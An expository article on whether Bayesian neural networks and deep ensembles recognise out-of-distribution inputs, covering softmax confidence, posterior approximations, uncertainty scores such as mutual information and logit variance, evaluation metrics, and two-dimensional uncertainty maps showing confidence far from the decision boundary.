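# Do Bayesian neural networks and deep ensembles recognise unfamiliar inputs? Evidence of overconfidence far from the decision boundary

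## What Bayesian networks and ensembles promise about unfamiliar inputs

A neural-network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and gives a probability to each class on a fixed list, even when the input resembles nothing in its training data. A network trained on handwritten digits will still divide its probability among the ten digits when shown a letter, and it may put nearly all of it on one of them. Many researchers expect Bayesian neural networks and deep ensembles to handle such inputs better. Both methods combine the predictions of many networks, in the hope that these predictions will differ when an input is unlike anything in the training data. In many experiments, however, the combined prediction becomes uncertain only near the boundary between two classes and stays confident elsewhere, even very far from any data.

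### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(class k | x) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Logits of 5, 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.946, 0.047 and 0.006. Doubling all three logits raises the top probability to 0.9975. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, and wide gaps bring the top probability close to one.

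With two classes, the predicted probabilities depend only on f, the logit of the first class minus that of the second. The probability of the first class is σ(f) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f)), where σ is the logistic function. This probability is close to 1 when f is large and positive, and close to 0 when f is large and negative.

Confidence is the largest class probability in the model's final prediction. For two classes it equals σ(|f|), which ranges from 0.5 to 1. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two classes are equally probable. With two classes, f = 0 on the boundary and confidence is at its minimum of 0.5.

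Ordinary training produces a point-estimate network, which has a single set of weights fitted to the data. The softmax formula does not measure how far an input lies from the training data, and the training objective does not supply this information either. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, point out that the usual loss is an average over inputs from the training distribution. Training therefore controls the network's uncertainty only on such inputs, unless examples from outside that distribution are deliberately included.

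### Many networks in place of one

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) does not commit to a single set of weights. It starts from a prior p(w), a distribution over weights that expresses what the modeller finds plausible before seeing any data. A Gaussian centred on zero is a common choice. Bayes' rule then reweights every setting w by how well it explains the training data D, which consists of inputs x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ:

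p(w | D) ∝ p(w) × p(y₁ | x₁, w) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, w)

The reweighted distribution is the posterior. To classify a new input x, the BNN averages the predictions of all weight settings, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The physicist David MacKay was an early advocate of this average. In *The evidence framework applied to classification networks* (1992), he proposed a simple approximation to the integral and described its effect as a "moderation" of the outputs of the single most probable network.

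What moderation does is easiest to see in a two-class formula that Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, take over from that early work. Suppose that, for some input, f varies across the plausible weight settings like a Gaussian with mean m and variance v. The averaged probability is then roughly

σ( m / √(1 + πv/8) )

When m = 4 and all plausible networks agree exactly (v = 0), the confidence is 0.98. It is still 0.97 at v = 1, and falls to 0.77 at v = 25 and 0.65 at v = 100. So averaging lowers confidence substantially only where the plausible logits spread widely compared with their mean. The formula also leaves the decision boundary unchanged, since m = 0 gives 0.5 whatever the variance.

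Nobody can compute the posterior of a realistic network exactly, so every BNN in use is an approximation. Mean-field variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, usually one independent Gaussian per weight, and adjusts the means and widths to match the true posterior as closely as that form allows. This approximation ignores correlations between weights. To make a prediction, the modeller draws a handful of weight settings from the simpler distribution and averages their softmax outputs.

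Monte Carlo dropout needs less computation. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on at test time, running the same input through the network several times and averaging the outputs. Whether this is Bayesian is debatable, because people often set the dropout rate without reference to the data, while a real posterior has to depend on the data.

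The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network and requires no retraining. It approximates the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. The Gaussian is narrower in directions where the posterior falls off more sharply, meaning that a small change in the weights would worsen the fit more. Its covariance is the inverse of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the negative log-posterior. The last-layer Laplace approximation does this only for the final layer's weights and keeps the earlier layers fixed.

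Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is among the methods that need the most computation. It treats the weights as the position of a particle rolling over a landscape in which low ground corresponds to high posterior probability, and it records the position at intervals. If HMC runs for long enough, the recorded positions are samples from the true posterior. This can take a very long time for a large network, so HMC is mostly used as a reference for judging methods that need less computation.

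Deep ensembles achieve a similar result more simply. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2017), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained several networks separately on the same data and averaged their predicted probabilities with equal weight. They recommended five networks by default. Each network starts from different random weights and is trained on the examples in a different random order. Because a neural network's loss has many local optima, this randomness was enough to make the networks differ. Giving each network its own resampled dataset, the standard way to diversify an ensemble, made results worse because such a sample holds only about 63% of the distinct training examples. The method also included optional adversarial training, which adds slightly perturbed copies of the training inputs to smooth the predictions.

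Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2021) instead follows an argument by Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov and treats an ensemble as another approximation to the Bayesian average, in which a few trained networks represent the whole posterior. The distinction matters little for unfamiliar inputs, because BNNs and ensembles both average the predictions of a collection of networks that fit the data.

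### The promise

An averaged probability of 0.5 can arise when every network in the collection gives 0.5, or when half give 0.99 and the rest give 0.01. The first case reflects aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data and remains even when the right model is known. For example, even a perfect model would be uncertain whether a badly blurred photograph shows a cat or a dog. The second case reflects epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is right. It appears as disagreement between plausible models, and more data can reduce it. An averaged probability mixes the two kinds, so separating them requires a score computed from the individual networks' predictions.

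For detecting unfamiliar inputs, the epistemic kind is the interesting one. The argument for using it goes like this:

1. Every plausible model has to fit the training data, so plausible models agree on inputs that resemble the data.
2. Away from the data nothing forces them to agree, so they disagree.
3. Disagreement therefore reveals inputs unlike the training data.

D'Angelo and Henning state nearly the same thing as an assumption that must hold before anyone can use a BNN in this way. It does hold for some Bayesian models, such as Gaussian processes (GPs). A GP is a distribution placed directly on functions rather than on network weights, and its kernel sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. Under the common RBF kernel, this correlation depends only on the distance d between the inputs and equals exp(−d²/2l²), where l is a chosen length scale. With a single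 noise-free training point, l = 1 and a prior variance of 1, the posterior variance is zero at that point, 0.63 one unit away and 0.98 two units away. The data therefore constrain the plausible functions near the training point, but have little effect beyond a few length scales in any direction.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which is also its weakest part. Models may agree away from the data even though nothing forces them to. Whether they disagree there depends on the prior and the method used to approximate the posterior, and D'Angelo and Henning dispute the step for ordinary networks.

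Still, people had reasons to expect BNNs to be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues credit MacKay's 1992 work with showing experimentally that a BNN's predictive uncertainty is naturally high in regions without training data. They also say that a principal goal of the field is low confidence on test cases that the training data do not explain well, most obviously points "far away" from the data.

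In the ensemble paper, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues wrote that a network should report high uncertainty when it is tested on a completely different dataset from the one it was trained on, because the new inputs would lie far from the training data. They checked this by training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and testing on NotMNIST, a set of images of letters in the same format. As they added networks, the ensemble's predictions on letters spread over more classes much faster than those of Monte Carlo dropout, which remained highly confident about some letters. The ensemble's members agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1.

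That result is encouraging, but it comes from one of the few dataset pairs in the paper, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues warned that even exact Bayesian averaging is not guaranteed to cope with a shift in the inputs. More researchers adopted the method than heeded the warning. D'Angelo and Henning observe that later papers often introduced a new approximation to the posterior and then showed how well it detects foreign data. This gives the impression that the true posterior would be a good detector, which the experiments in those papers could not establish.

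### Far from the data, far from the boundary

"Far away" can mean far from the training data or far from the decision boundary, and treating these as the same causes much confusion. A small example with made-up numbers shows the difference.

In a simple example, the training points form two round clusters in a plane, each about one unit in radius. The left-hand class is centred near (−2, 0) and the right-hand class near (2, 0). An ensemble has two members, both linear classifiers. The first computes f = 3x + 0.3y + 1 and the second f = 3x − 0.3y − 1, where positive values indicate the right-hand class. Both classify every training point correctly. Their boundaries are slightly tilted lines that cross between the clusters, and the boundary of the averaged prediction is the vertical line x = 0. The table compares their predictions at four test points with those of an ideal model, which is confident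 only where it has data to support it.

| Test point | Distance from nearest cluster centre | Distance from boundary | Ideal model's confidence | Members' probabilities for the right-hand class | Confidence of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), inside a cluster | 0 | 2 | near 1 | 0.999 and 0.993 | 0.996 |
| (0, 0), between the clusters | 2 | 0 | near 0.5 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.5 |
| (0, 50), far out along the boundary | 50 | 0 | near 0.5 | almost 1 and almost 0 | 0.5 |
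| (50, 0), far out to one side | 48 | 50 | near 0.5 | almost 1 and almost 1 | almost 1 |

At the first three points, the ensemble behaves like the ideal model. In the gap between the clusters, its members disagree mildly about where to draw the line. Because their lines tilt slightly differently, the members contradict each other completely far up the boundary. Someone who tested the ensemble only there would conclude that it recognises unfamiliar inputs very well.

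At (50, 0) the two values of f are 151 and 149. The members still differ by 2, as they did at the centre of the cluster, but that gap is too small to matter next to a mean of 150, so the average is more confident here than in the middle of the training data. A boundary-only model is one that behaves this way, with uncertainty near the decision boundary and confidence everywhere else, whether or not there was training data there. The failure to look for is therefore confidence at the far-side point. A GP classifier with an RBF kernel of suitable length scale would avoid this, because its mean and its correlation with the data both fade with distance, leaving a predicted probability of about 0.5.

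A straight line and a rule that bends back just past the cluster fit the data equally well, and an ideal model has to consider both. The ensemble may well be right about (50, 0), which belongs to the right-hand class if the true rule is a straight line. But a correct prediction reached by lucky extrapolation is no evidence that the ensemble has detected anything unusual about the input.

Real networks draw curved boundaries in many dimensions, and the pattern can appear there too. Ulmer and Cinà trained a small neural classifier on synthetic two-dimensional data and mapped its uncertainty. They found open regions of constant certainty extending well beyond the training points, with exceptions along the decision boundaries. Images can also fall far from a boundary. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a classifier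 that knows only cars and trucks and is shown a dog. The dog looks very little like either vehicle, but if some of its features happen to match those that separate trucks from cars, it can land far on the truck side of the boundary, and the model may confidently call it a truck.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

An unfamiliar input is usually called out-of-distribution, or OOD, and an input like the training data is called in-distribution. The distinction is obvious in the plane with two clusters, but people disagree about where it lies in real data, and no mathematical definition is generally accepted. D'Angelo and Henning think that without a definition, there is no basis for proving that a detection method works.

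The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that most work counts an input as out-of-distribution (OOD) when its true class is absent from the training data. It also offers a looser definition, which covers any input to which the model cannot or is not meant to generalise. The appearance of new classes is called semantic shift. In covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the inputs look different, as when cartoons replace photographs or scans come from another hospital's machine. A thesis, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), reports that researchers still disagree about the definition, with some admitting only new classes and others including changes of style, context or domain.

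The definition is hard to apply under covariate shift. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and brightened the test images step by step. Accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Because the images changed gradually, any cut-off for when they left the distribution is a choice. Guérin and colleagues also argue that only the training examples are indisputably in-distribution, since in a space with as many dimensions as an image has pixels, even ordinary test images hardly ever lie between training images.

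They would rather drop the question and ask whether the model is wrong about an input. That makes sense for someone who wants to catch errors in a working system, but error and unfamiliarity are different properties. A model can correctly classify an unusual image, such as a slightly brightened cat, and misclassify a typical one. BNNs and ensembles are supposed to recognise unfamiliar inputs, so testing whether they do requires some definition of unfamiliarity.

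An OOD input here is one that is very unlikely, or impossible, under the distribution that produced the training data, a definition that follows D'Angelo and Henning. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) similarly defines OOD inputs as those whose probability density under a reference distribution is arbitrarily small. The definition refers only to the data, so whether an input is OOD does not depend on the model being tested. Ambiguity does not make an input OOD either, so a blurred photograph of a kind that is common in the training set is in-distribution, however hard it is to label.

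Unfamiliar inputs can still have high density under the training distribution. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) gives an example in which the training data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a second dataset comes from a Gaussian with the same mean and a tiny standard deviation ε. Under the training distribution, the average log-density is −½ log 2π − ½ for the training data and −½ log 2π − ε²/2 for the second dataset, which is higher. No single point in the second dataset looks odd, and the shift is visible only in how closely the whole set clusters around zero.

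In many dimensions, this problem also affects single points. Nearly all samples from a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions lie about 32 units from the centre, and almost none fall near the centre, even though the density is highest there. A "very unlikely" input is therefore best understood as one in a region where samples from the training distribution almost never fall, which is not quite the same as one at a point of low density.

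Even on that reading, the definition covers many types of OOD input, and a model may recognise some and miss others. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal distinguish four types of OOD data: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. They worry that researchers will make progress on one type and believe it holds for all, so they ask them to state which shift they tested.

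## Choosing a score for the model's uncertainty

A BNN or an ensemble produces many predictions for each input, and a tester has to reduce them to one uncertainty score that should be high when the input is OOD. Different scores can rank the same inputs in opposite orders, so whether a model passes a test may depend on which score the tester uses.

### Six scores

Suppose there are M models, which may be ensemble members or samples from a posterior. Let p_m(k) be the probability that model m gives to class k, and let p̄(k) be the average of p_m(k) over the M models. The entropy of a prediction is H(p) = −Σ_k p(k) log p(k). It is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum of log K when all K classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the maximum for two classes is log 2, or about 0.693 nats.

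| Score | Formula | Uncertainty it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 1 − max_k p̄(k) | total |
| Predictive entropy | H(p̄) | total |
| Expected entropy | (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) | aleatoric |
| Mutual information | H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) | epistemic |
| Class variance | Σ_k (1/M) Σ_m (p_m(k) − p̄(k))² | epistemic |
| Logit variance (two classes) | (1/M) Σ_m (f_m − f̄)² | epistemic, before the softmax |

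Maximum probability is confidence subtracted from one, so that a higher value means more uncertainty.

Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual models. It is zero only when all models give the same probabilities. It is called mutual information because it is also the amount one expects to learn about the right weights from seeing the input's true label.

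*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) derives several of these scores with one method, which starts from a loss function and assumes that one of the M models is true. Total uncertainty is the expected loss from predicting p̄, aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss that would remain if you knew which model was true, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference. With log loss, these are predictive entropy, expected entropy and mutual information. With Brier loss, a squared error, the epistemic part is class variance. Zero-one loss, which counts wrong answers, gives maximum probability as the total. Its epistemic part is zero whenever all models favour the same class, however much their confidence varies.

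Expected entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty only on inputs that the data could contain. On other inputs, aleatoric uncertainty has no meaning, as Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. A handwritten letter, for example, has no true distribution over the ten digits, so high expected entropy on it shows only that the individual models are unsure.

With two classes, logit variance is the variance of f. With more classes, taking the variance of the gaps between logits avoids counting differences that don't affect the predictions. Only the gaps affect the probabilities, so two models can differ in their raw logits while making identical predictions.

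### Four models, four inputs

In this made-up example, four models sort each input into one of two classes.

| Input | Averaged confidence | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Class variance | Logit variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) All four give 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (b) They give 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 | 0.48 | 21 |
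| (c) Their logits f are 5, 10, 20, 40 | 0.998 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.00002 | 180 |
| (d) Their logits f are 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.981 | 0.093 | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.0006 | 1.25 |

Inputs (a) and (b) are the cases of ambiguity and disagreement from the previous section. Maximum probability is the same for both inputs, and so is predictive entropy, but mutual information separates them completely.

For input (c), the largest logit is eight times the smallest, but σ(5) is 0.993 and σ(40) is practically 1. The softmax has saturated, so the models' disagreement almost disappears from the probabilities. Input (d) might be an ordinary familiar input on which the models agree fairly well. Every probability-based score in the table ranks (d) as more uncertain than (c), even though the logit variance of (c) is 144 times that of (d). Inputs far from the decision boundary, where logits are large, can look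 like (c), and a tester who saves only the probabilities will miss the disagreement.

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, give the general bound. If the models' average probability for a class is μ, the variance of that probability is at most μ(1 − μ), whatever the logits are, so it must approach zero as μ approaches 0 or 1. They propose dividing each class's variance by 2μ to keep rare classes from dropping out of the score. The sum over classes then approximates mutual information. This correction does not undo saturation, and the order is still wrong, with a corrected sum of about 0.0025 for (c) and 0.0084 for (d).

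Logit variance can only reveal disagreement that exists. For the two linear classifiers of the previous section, it is 1 both at the centre of the right-hand cluster and far out to the side, and no other score here makes them look more uncertain far out than inside the cluster. Logit variance is therefore worth computing even when it is not the main score, because it helps show whether the main score is hiding disagreement or there is none to find.

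### From scores to a test result

The tester computes the score on a set of familiar inputs and a set of OOD inputs, and usually summarises how well it separates them with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of familiar inputs flagged by mistake, at every possible threshold. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the area equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random familiar one. Perfect separation gives 100% and guessing gives 50%. A single point-estimate network scored by mutual information gets exactly 50%, as *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) reports for its baseline, because mutual information measures disagreement between models and is zero for every input when there is only one model.

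An AUROC below 50% means that the score tends to rank OOD inputs as more familiar than in-distribution ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained an ordinary network on 500 handwritten digits and tested it on Omniglot, a collection of characters from 50 alphabets. The entropy of the network's prediction had an AUROC of 14.5%. Using the largest logit as a measure of familiarity gave 5.6%, so the network nearly always produced a larger top logit for an Omniglot character than for a digit. This is consistent with confidence far from the decision boundary, although the experiment did not measure where the boundary was.

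Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 85.5%, but nobody would have known in advance to reverse it, because the same entropy score reached 85.8% in its normal direction when Raina and Schmah used 1,000 training digits. A very low AUROC can also come from a sign error, which is easy to make. The appendix of *Trust Issues* (2020), for example, describes entropy as low when probability is spread evenly over the classes, although the formula gives high entropy in that case.

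AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, or FPR95, uses only the threshold at which the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector also accepts at that threshold, so lower is better. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) defines it this way, with familiar inputs as the "positive" class. Raina (2025), in *Logit Disagreement*, makes OOD the positive class and so reports the same quantity as the false negative rate at 95% true negative rate. Raina and Schmah also make OOD positive but write FPR95. Taken literally, their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, which is a different number. Anyone comparing FPR95 across papers therefore has to check which class was positive.

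The choice between AUROC and FPR95 can affect which uncertainty score looks better. When Raina tested a BNN trained on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs with different classes, mutual information and a logit-based score both had AUROCs of 89.8%. At the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, mutual information missed 53.5% of the OOD images and the logit-based score missed 44.4%.

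AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores. A model with 99.9% confidence on every familiar input and 99.8% on every OOD input would have an AUROC of 100% and an FPR95 of zero, even though it is almost certain about the OOD inputs. Mean maximum confidence, the average of max_k p̄(k) over a set of inputs, shows this high confidence when it is reported separately for familiar and OOD data. For K classes, it lies between 1/K and 1.

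Averages can also mislead, because a mean confidence of 0.75 can describe a model that is always moderately confident or one that alternates between 0.5 and 1. Toure and Stephens found a similar problem with class variance on hospital records. Mean class variance was 1.71 times as high on OOD patients as on familiar ones, a larger ratio than for mutual information, but class variance had a lower AUROC than mutual information because its scores for the two groups overlapped more.

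### What the comparisons found

Several studies have compared these scores on the same trained models. One of them, *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022), also includes averaged energy, where energy is −log Σ_k exp(z_k). This measures how small the logits are, not whether the models agree. The table gives selected AUROCs in per cent.

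| Study and model | Familiar data → OOD data | Total uncertainty | Mutual information | Other scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukhoti and colleagues, 5-network ensemble | CIFAR-10 → house numbers (SVHN) | 97.7 (entropy) | 97.2 | |
| Mukhoti and colleagues, 3-network ensemble | ImageNet → ImageNet-O | 51.2 (entropy) | 55.5 | |
| Raina, mean-field BNN | MNIST → clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 98.8 (entropy) | 95.8 | 98.1 (logit disagreement) |
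| Raina, mean-field BNN | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 96.7 (entropy) | 94.8 | 96.8 (logit disagreement) |
| Raina and Schmah, BNN with 5,000 training images | CIFAR-10 → textures | 96.9 (entropy) | 56.4 | 97.6 (largest averaged logit) |
| Xia and Bouganis, 5-network ensemble | 200 ImageNet classes → plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 91.1 (entropy) | 82.0 | 92.4 (averaged energy) |
| Hofman and colleagues, 5-network ensemble | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | | 87.2 | 86.8 (class variance), 77.6 (zero-one) |
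| Toure and Stephens, low-rank BNN | Fashion-MNIST → Japanese characters | 66.5 (maximum probability) | 72.4 | 71.0 (class variance), 73.5 (per-class sum) |
| Toure and Stephens, low-rank BNN | Intensive-care patients → newborns | 68.8 (maximum probability) | 80.2 | 77.8 (class variance), 81.5 (per-class sum) |

Mutual information is the best score in some rows and close to useless in others. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies mostly address different questions and much of the remaining disagreement has a plausible explanation.

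Some of the apparent conflict arises because the studies compared mutual information with different scores. Hofman and colleagues found that it detected OOD inputs better than the Brier and zero-one epistemic measures with dropout, ensembles and the Laplace approximation. Their OOD tables do not include predictive entropy, so this result is compatible with Raina's, in which entropy beat mutual information on seven of eight dataset pairs. Hofman and colleagues also caution that the ranking may depend on the kind of shift.

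Predictive entropy can also be high for familiar inputs that are ambiguous. Mukhoti and colleagues added digits that could pass for more than one number to MNIST and used Fashion-MNIST as the OOD set. The entropies of the clothing images were spread across the whole range and overlapped with those of the digits. In a one-dimensional example, an ensemble of five networks had high predictive entropy both for ambiguous familiar inputs and for inputs in a gap in the data, but its mutual information was high only in the gap.

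Predictive entropy is the sum of mutual information and the average entropy of the individual models. If two inputs have the same predictive entropy, the one with higher mutual information must therefore have lower average entropy. At least one model is then more confident about this less familiar input, so the entropy of a single network is a poor guide to unfamiliarity. On clean datasets such as CIFAR-10, however, few familiar inputs are ambiguous, so high predictive entropy mostly comes from unfamiliarity, and mixing the two kinds of uncertainty does little harm.

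That explains why predictive entropy can match mutual information, but not why mutual information sometimes does much worse. Xia and Bouganis give a convincing explanation. Mutual information is large only when networks disagree confidently, as in (b). If every network is uncertain about an OOD photograph, as it should be, their predictions are all spread out and can't differ much, so mutual information is low. On iNaturalist, mutual information had an FPR95 of 90%, against 59% for the entropy of a single network.

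The exception in their study was ImageNet-O, whose images were selected because a trained network classified them confidently. Mutual information did best on this dataset, and it also beat predictive entropy in the results of Mukhoti and colleagues. Of the datasets in the table, ImageNet-O comes closest to testing for overconfidence, so the result favours mutual information here, although its AUROC of 55.5% is hardly better than guessing.

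The spread of the posterior probably matters too. In Raina and Schmah's CIFAR-10 experiment, mutual information scored only 56.4% on textures. It scored 93.9% on the same OOD set in Raina's separate study, which multiplied the standard deviations of the final layer by 100 at test time to make the sampled models vary more. The two experiments also differ in network and amount of training data, so the gap can't be attributed to the scaling alone. But a posterior that is too narrow produces nearly identical models, which leaves little disagreement to measure. Toure and Stephens likewise concluded that the posterior approximation affects the results at least as much as the score does. Their three epistemic scores reached 75.0%, 75.2% and 75.3% with a deep ensemble on the intensive-care data.

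Paplhám and colleagues explain why no score is likely to be best in every setting. The best possible OOD score is the likelihood ratio p_ood(x) / p_id(x), the density of the input under the OOD data divided by its density under the familiar data. This ratio doesn't include the classes or the classifier's loss. For a Bayesian model, mutual information instead estimates the log loss expected from uncertainty about the true weights. The two often rise together, but they don't have to, and a different OOD set changes the ratio without changing the model.

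### Which scores to compute

A tester should save every model's logits for every input. All the scores above then cost almost nothing extra.

The main score should match the claim under test. If the claim is that users can trust the model's stated confidence on unfamiliar inputs, maximum probability and mean maximum confidence are the obvious choices, because users see the averaged prediction. If the claim is that plausible models disagree away from the data, mutual information tests it more directly. Low mutual information can mean that the models are all confident, which is the failure at issue here, or that they are all unsure, which may be good behaviour. Reporting predictive entropy and expected entropy as well shows which is the case.

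The choice between mutual information and variance of the probabilities seems to matter less. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) compared mutual information with the standard deviation of the predicted probability and found that they ranked test samples in nearly the same order. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that equals 1 for identical orders, was between 0.86 and 0.98 for a BNN and an ensemble. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* found AUROC differences of half a percentage point or less. Hofman and colleagues, however, found larger gaps with ImageNet models. Mutual information also has the practical advantage that it splits predictive entropy exactly.

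Logit scores need more care because there are two kinds. Energy and the largest averaged logit rate inputs with large logits as more familiar. They do well on common photograph benchmarks but are a bad choice far from the boundary, where unfamiliar inputs can also have large logits. Logit variance and Raina's disagreement score measure how much the logits differ between models. Raina's score takes the predicted class's logit from each model, replaces negative values with a tiny positive number, and divides each by their total to get weights η_m. The score is 1 / Σ_m η_m², which equals M when all models agree and 1 when a single model dominates. It is 2.6 for input (c) and 3.8 for input (d), correctly indicating more disagreement on (c).

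Because this score uses relative differences, it can still miss an absolute gap that stays fixed as the logits grow. Logit variance, by contrast, depends on the scale of the logits, so values from two different networks are not directly comparable. I would be wary of using either as the only evidence that a model recognises unfamiliar inputs, since disagreement hidden in the logits does not help a user who sees 99.8% confidence.

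The tester should choose the score before looking at the OOD results. With half a dozen scores and several OOD sets, one combination will usually look good by chance, and a score chosen because it worked on textures may fail on another dataset.

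## Testing with two-dimensional maps and scaled inputs

Researchers can't measure exactly how far a real photograph lies from the training data or the decision boundary, so many start with artificial inputs, for which they can control both distances. Some train a classifier on points in a plane and map its uncertainty there. Others multiply an image by larger and larger numbers and track how the model's confidence changes. Both tests reach inputs far from the data and the boundary, where a model that is uncertain only near the boundary is overconfident.

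### How to draw a map

1. Generate two-dimensional training data. Most studies use "two moons", a pair of interlocking crescents with some random noise, where each crescent is a class. Others use round Gaussian clusters.
2. Train the model as usual and check its accuracy on held-out points.
3. Lay a grid over an area several times as wide as the data, and compute the uncertainty score at every grid point.
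4. Colour each grid point by its score, then draw the training points and the decision boundary on top.
5. Look at the outer regions on both sides of the boundary. A boundary-only model has an uncertain band along the boundary and is confident on either side of it, right up to the edge of the map.

The grid has to be wide because the uncertain band may cover much of the area just outside the data, and the model may become confident again farther out. Kristiadi and colleagues show both a close-up and a zoomed-out view of the same toy model, which is good practice.

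If a tester scales the colours to each map separately, the same yellow will represent different levels of uncertainty on different maps, which can mislead readers. Using the same colour range for every map avoids this, as does printing the confidence at a few outer points.

With two classes, predictive entropy depends only on the averaged confidence, so maps of entropy and maximum probability have the same contours. Plotting logit variance alongside one of them is more useful than plotting both.

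### Maps of ensembles and dropout

The best-known map of this kind is the opening figure of *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020), which compares two methods on the two moons dataset. A deep ensemble is uncertain only along a diagonal line between the two crescents of data and certain everywhere else. The paper's own method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), is certain on the crescents and uncertain away from them.

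DUQ is a single network that replaces the softmax with distances. It computes a feature vector h(x) for the input, and each class c has its own matrix W_c and a centroid e_c, which is a typical position for that class. The score for the class is

K_c(x) = exp( −‖W_c h(x) − e_c‖² / (2nl²) )

where n is the number of coordinates in the centroid and l is a length scale. At l = 0.3, the value used for two moons, an input that misses the centroid by 0.3 in every coordinate scores 0.61. One that misses by 0.9 scores 0.011. Softmax probabilities must add up to one, but these scores can all be low together, so DUQ can reject every class.

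Each ensemble member had three layers of 20 units, like DUQ, and was trained on 1,000 points. Van Amersfoort and colleagues left out the usual penalty on large weights to encourage different solutions, but the members still generalised in nearly the same way. The researchers attributed this to the simplicity of the data.

The comparison somewhat favours DUQ. Its accuracy on two moons hardly depended on the length scale, but a good-looking uncertainty map required a small length scale and a penalty that keeps the scores from changing too fast or too slowly with the input. Without this penalty, DUQ was also certain very far from the data, and a version that only prevented fast changes was no better. The ensemble had no equivalent settings. *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2021) recounts a later finding that DUQ's network can map OOD inputs close to training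 data, so a score based on distance fails to flag them.

There is more support for the ensemble's map. In *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024), a softmax network, Monte Carlo dropout and a deep ensemble are all uncertain along the boundary between the two moons and certain elsewhere. Mukhoti and colleagues, who used an ensemble of three networks, also attribute ensembles' poor results on this dataset to its simplicity. However, all three papers were proposing an alternative to ensembles, which gave the researchers a reason to choose a dataset on which ensembles do badly.

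Ulmer and Cinà, who had no rival method to promote, trained on 500 points from two moons and searched over 200 configurations for the ordinary network and for dropout. For each uncertainty map, they drew a second map showing how fast the score changes as the input moves. For dropout and a plain ensemble, this rate was close to zero over large open areas, which means the score had settled at a fixed level there, as it did for the single network in the first section.

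The second map has to be read together with the first, because uncertainty can be constant and still be high. A model that gave a probability of 0.5 everywhere outside the data would also have a flat second map, even though its predictions there would be appropriately uncertain.

Ulmer and Cinà also tested an anchored ensemble, which pulls each member towards its own random set of weights so that the members stay different. Its map in the main text does not show the same uniform regions. Ulmer and Cinà suggest that diversity among members explains the difference. This is plausible, but the maps in that figure use different scores, with class variance for the plain ensemble and mutual information for the anchored ensemble and dropout.

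The appendix allows a fairer comparison because it maps every model with every score. In the predictive entropy maps, the uncertain band is fuzzier for the plain ensemble than for a single network, and wider still for the anchored ensemble. But Ulmer and Cinà found regions of constant certainty even in the anchored ensemble's map. Anchoring therefore seems to widen the uncertain area without making the averaged prediction uncertain everywhere outside the data.

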